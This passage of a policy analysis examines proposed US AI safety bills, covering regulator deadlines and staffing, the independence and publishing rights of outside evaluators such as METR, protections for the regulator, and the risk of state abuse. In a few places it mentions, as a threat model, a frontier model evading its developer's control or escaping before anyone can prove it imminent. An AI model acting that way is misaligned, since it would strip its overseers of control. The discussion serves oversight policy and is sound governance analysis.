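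### When the regulator runs out of time

The outcome of a review may depend on whether the law allows an activity to proceed when the regulator misses its deadline. American regulation has precedents for both rules. Companies planning a large merger must notify the competition authorities and usually wait 30 days. If the authorities do not ask for more information by then, the merger can go ahead. The Food and Drug Administration has target dates for reviewing new medicines, but a medicine cannot go on sale just because the agency misses one.

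Under a licensing law like MONITOR, as with drug approval, a developer would by default have to wait for approval before releasing a model, unless the law treated an unanswered application as approved. Under a law like FRONTIER, which lets the government intervene against a model, the developer could by default release it if the government did nothing. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a plan for a similar release check, warned that the check would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity".

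If companies may release a system unless the regulator objects, a shortage of staff puts the public at risk and gives the companies little reason to complain. If they must wait for the regulator's answer, the shortage loses them money, and they will demand a better-staffed regulator or an easier test. Drug companies were in this position in 1992, when Congress introduced fees to pay for more reviewers. AI companies could afford similar fees, though a regulator that depends on them has a reason to please the companies that pay them.

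The number of testers required may be surprisingly small. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers. Suppose each releases six models a year and each model takes six testers four weeks:

5 × 6 × 6 × 4 = 720 weeks of work a year

At 45 working weeks per person, that is 16 testers, but the regulator would need 30 at once if all five companies finished a model in the same month. Permanent teams inside the companies would cost more. Placing a dozen evaluators at each company would take 60 people and cost $21 million a year, at the Institute for Progress's estimate of $350,000 per employee. That is about twice CAISSI's present allocation, and it excludes the staff needed to write standards or defend the regulator's decisions in court. The sum is still tiny for the federal government, so finding 60 people with the right skills would probably be harder than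 paying them.

### Who tests, who pays and who may publish

The main arguments for private testers are speed and skill. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), defending the June draft that preceded FRONTIER, described private verifiers as "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". They can also pay more than the civil service. The Institute for Security and Technology replies that government testers could be faster and more independent, because there are only about five companies to cover and the private industry that such plans assume does not yet exist. This is convincing while there are so few companies, but it would be less so if fifty were training frontier models.

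Some developers have started giving outside evaluators internal access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to its own employees', and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic's "An update on independent evaluators" states that the company cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's "Our first phase of embedded assessments" states that each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but that OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

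These agreements give outsiders far more access than the British institute gets. They also show how much the right to publish matters. In November, METR's "Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026" estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had until October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but readers have to take the central finding largely on trust, and Anthropic, which had the most at stake, decided what they could see. A public regulator could read the full version and decide whether the redactions were justified.

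The companies also chose these evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. It proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators, so that they would not need to please the companies they examine. The SI Force's deadline does not address this problem, because it has developers hire their own auditors.

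A draft bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress is more permissive. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine a company and its models. The company could pay them as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). This rules out a bonus for a good result, but the company could still decline to rehire an evaluator the next year because it reported a bad one.

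An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much auditors' independence matters. Polluting factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. For some of the factories, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). These auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

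This is good evidence for a clearinghouse, but only part of the method would transfer easily to AI. Random assignment and central payment would work similarly, although there would be few qualified evaluators to choose from. Rechecking would be harder because, while a second inspector can measure a chimney's emissions again, two competent and honest teams can reach different conclusions about a model's alignment.

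Government evaluators don't depend on AI developers for payment, but they don't automatically have the right to publish. The administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June, while METR and Anthropic's other outside evaluators have continued to publish. A law could let government and private evaluators check each other. It could give government evaluators access to everything and require the regulator to publish at least a summary of each result. Accredited private evaluators, paid from a common fund, could then repeat some of the tests.

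### Keeping the regulator independent

All three bills put the regulator in the Commerce Department, under a secretary whom the president can dismiss at any time. CAISSI is already there, and its staff have begun reporting informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out another weakness in the July version of FRONTIER, which would have let the commerce secretary appoint the new under secretary for AI without any set process. The president appoints the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. Senate confirmation would have made the nominee answer questions in public. It would not have prevented a later dismissal, but it would have slowed the appointment of a loyal replacement.

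Congress has traditionally protected regulators by putting them under a commission whose members the president can dismiss only for good reason. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, is the classic example. Its statute allows removal for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and the Supreme Court upheld that limit in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*.

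President Trump dismissed one of the commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter, in March 2025 without alleging any of these failings. In September 2025, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court let the dismissal take effect while it considered whether to overrule the 1935 decision. Under such an order, even a commissioner who eventually won could be out of office for a year or more, long enough for companies to release several generations of models. Congress would therefore be unwise to make protection from removal the main safeguard for an AI regulator. In a related order in May 2025, the court called the Federal Reserve "a uniquely structured, quasi-private entity", which suggests that it may keep a protection that a new AI commission could not claim.

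Other protections do not depend on the power to dismiss officials. A statute can order the regulator to publish its results by a fixed date, so that suppressing them would mean openly breaking the law. It can also require the secretary to give written reasons for overruling the testers. Funding the regulator through fees or a multi-year budget would make it harder to cut its money as punishment, though Congress could still change the law.

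Congress could also place a separate group of AI examiners in the legislative branch, alongside GAO, the congressional auditor that found weaknesses in how the FBI validated its genetic tests in the anthrax case. The group could investigate and publish without the president's permission. But it could not block a model, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress may not give executive powers to an official it can remove.

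The states offer another protection. Trahan's office argued in June that if state attorneys general could also enforce the law, the federal government would not be "a single point of failure". All three current bills leave stronger state laws in place, so a president who neutralised the federal regulator would still not control the regulators in California or New York. Neither state can currently test a model or stop its release, so they could preserve little more than disclosure requirements.

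### One body for every extreme risk

These bills deal only with AI, and Congress has separate proposals for biosafety and for DNA screening. In *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks* (2021), Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, who study catastrophic risks to New Zealand, proposed instead that one body should have an overview of every extreme risk the country faces.

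New Zealand already has examples of several forms such a body could take. A unit in the prime minister's department would be close to decisions and could push other departments to act, but a prime minister could quietly ignore it or give it other work whenever an ordinary crisis arose. A commission outside the departments, like the one that has advised on climate change since 2019, would be freer to disagree in public. The most independent form would be an officer of Parliament, such as the Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment, who investigates the government's actions and reports to Parliament but cannot order anyone to change course.

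The argument for a single body is that separate departments leave gaps. Britain's health department planned for influenza but never worked out what a long lockdown would do to schools or the economy. The June 2026 US order on AI defined covered models by their cyber abilities and left out biology. A single body responsible for all extreme risks would be more likely to notice both problems. It could also compare spending across risks, and might find that stores of food and fuel help in a war, a volcanic winter and a severe pandemic.

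A small body that covered many risks would lack specialist depth. With 20 staff and ten risks, it would have two people for each. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff for AI alone. Two people in Wellington could not test a frontier model and would struggle to judge the quality of a company's test. New Zealand has about five million people and no frontier developer, so it would have to rely on foreign testers whatever institution it set up.

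A general body is better suited to overseeing specialists than to replacing them. It could ask each department what it had assumed, which disasters it had left out and when it had last rehearsed its response. To do this, it would need the right to see classified assessments, and ministers would have to respond to its findings in writing. Without those powers, it would probably publish annual reports that ministers could ignore.

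For the United States, the bigger danger is that a single body would favour whichever risk was in the news. The Department of Homeland Security's planning scenarios were mostly about terrorism because its planners worked in the years after 2001. A body created in 2027 might well neglect pathogens because its founders would be thinking about AI. Specialist agencies are also less likely to fail together, whereas a poor director of a combined agency could damage both biosafety and AI testing.

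### When the state is the danger

Some people object to the whole project, arguing that a state strong enough to prevent a catastrophe could also oppress its citizens or cause a catastrophe itself.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the case for a very strong state in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He imagines a history in which anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. A small fraction of people would have done it, and no ordinary police force could have stopped them all.

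The argument depends on many people being able to cause a disaster. If *N* people can, and each independently has a probability *q* of trying, the chance that nobody tries is (1 − *q*)ᴺ, or about e^(−*Nq*) when *q* is small. With ten million capable people and a one-in-a-million chance for each, *Nq* is 10 and the chance that nobody tries is about 1 in 22,000. Bostrom concludes that surviving a black ball of this kind might take extremely effective preventive policing. He imagines everyone wearing a device that constantly records sound and video, with software and officials watching for forbidden activity. He does not recommend building this system now, and he acknowledges that a government could abuse it.

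Critics consider the danger of a totalitarian world government at least as serious as the catastrophes a permanent institution is meant to prevent. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that such a government could last far longer than past dictatorships, because its subjects would have no freer country to compare it with. He guessed that there was a 5% chance of one emerging within a thousand years and lasting a thousand more. Neither this figure nor Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn rests on measured probabilities. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp object that a small and unrepresentative group of thinkers has defined these risks, and they want far more democratic control over how societies respond.

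States have also caused the kind of harm these institutions are meant to prevent. In 1979 a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax that killed at least 66 people. The best-supported source of the anthrax in the 2001 letters is a flask in an American Army laboratory. The WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals in 2017, used a hacking tool that the National Security Agency had developed and lost control of. A regulator that held the weights of unreleased models, or a library of prompts that defeat their safeguards, would be an equally attractive target for thieves.

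A government can avoid much of this by controlling materials instead of watching people. Suppose, in the earlier calculation, that controls on DNA suppliers, laboratories and AI models reduced the number of people able to cause the disaster from ten million to ten thousand. *Nq* would fall from 10 to 0.01, and the chance that nobody tries would rise to 99%. The government would need to supervise a few hundred organisations and could leave everyone else alone. This works only while the dangerous step requires something scarce. If a capable model could run on an ordinary laptop and its weights were public, the state could control only its citizens, and Bostrom's argument would be much harder to answer.

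An AI regulator's powers are more likely to be abused against companies than against the whole population. Even without any of the three bills, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, while it was on bad terms with the company. A licensing system could let a president punish a company more quietly, by leaving its application unanswered. American courts can order an agency to end an unreasonable delay, but a lawsuit may outlast a model's commercial life. A fixed deadline for decisions and a duty to give written reasons would make such abuse harder, provided the regulator had enough staff to meet the deadline honestly.

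Another answer is to restrict when the government may act. Anthropic's draft bill would allow the government to block a model only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. This would make it hard for a president to use the power against a chatbot whose politics he disliked. But *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The main difficulty is the word "imminent", because by the time anyone could show that a model was about to escape, it might already have escaped.

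The SAFE AI Act has a similar trigger for emergencies. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes a targeted power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". For ordinary cases, the Act would rely on published standards, civil penalties and due process. That is a better division, because a company can know in advance what a standard requires and can challenge a penalty in court. The bill's power to limit the growth of AI capabilities is the hardest to confine. It could slow a dangerous race, but an official could use it to hold back one company while a favoured rival caught up. Congress could require the same limits for every developer above a given size, and make the power expire after a few years unless Congress voted to renew it.

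If these bills were rejected, the government would still have power over AI companies. In June it used export controls without a published safety standard, an independent test or a duty to explain its decision, and it could do so again at any time.
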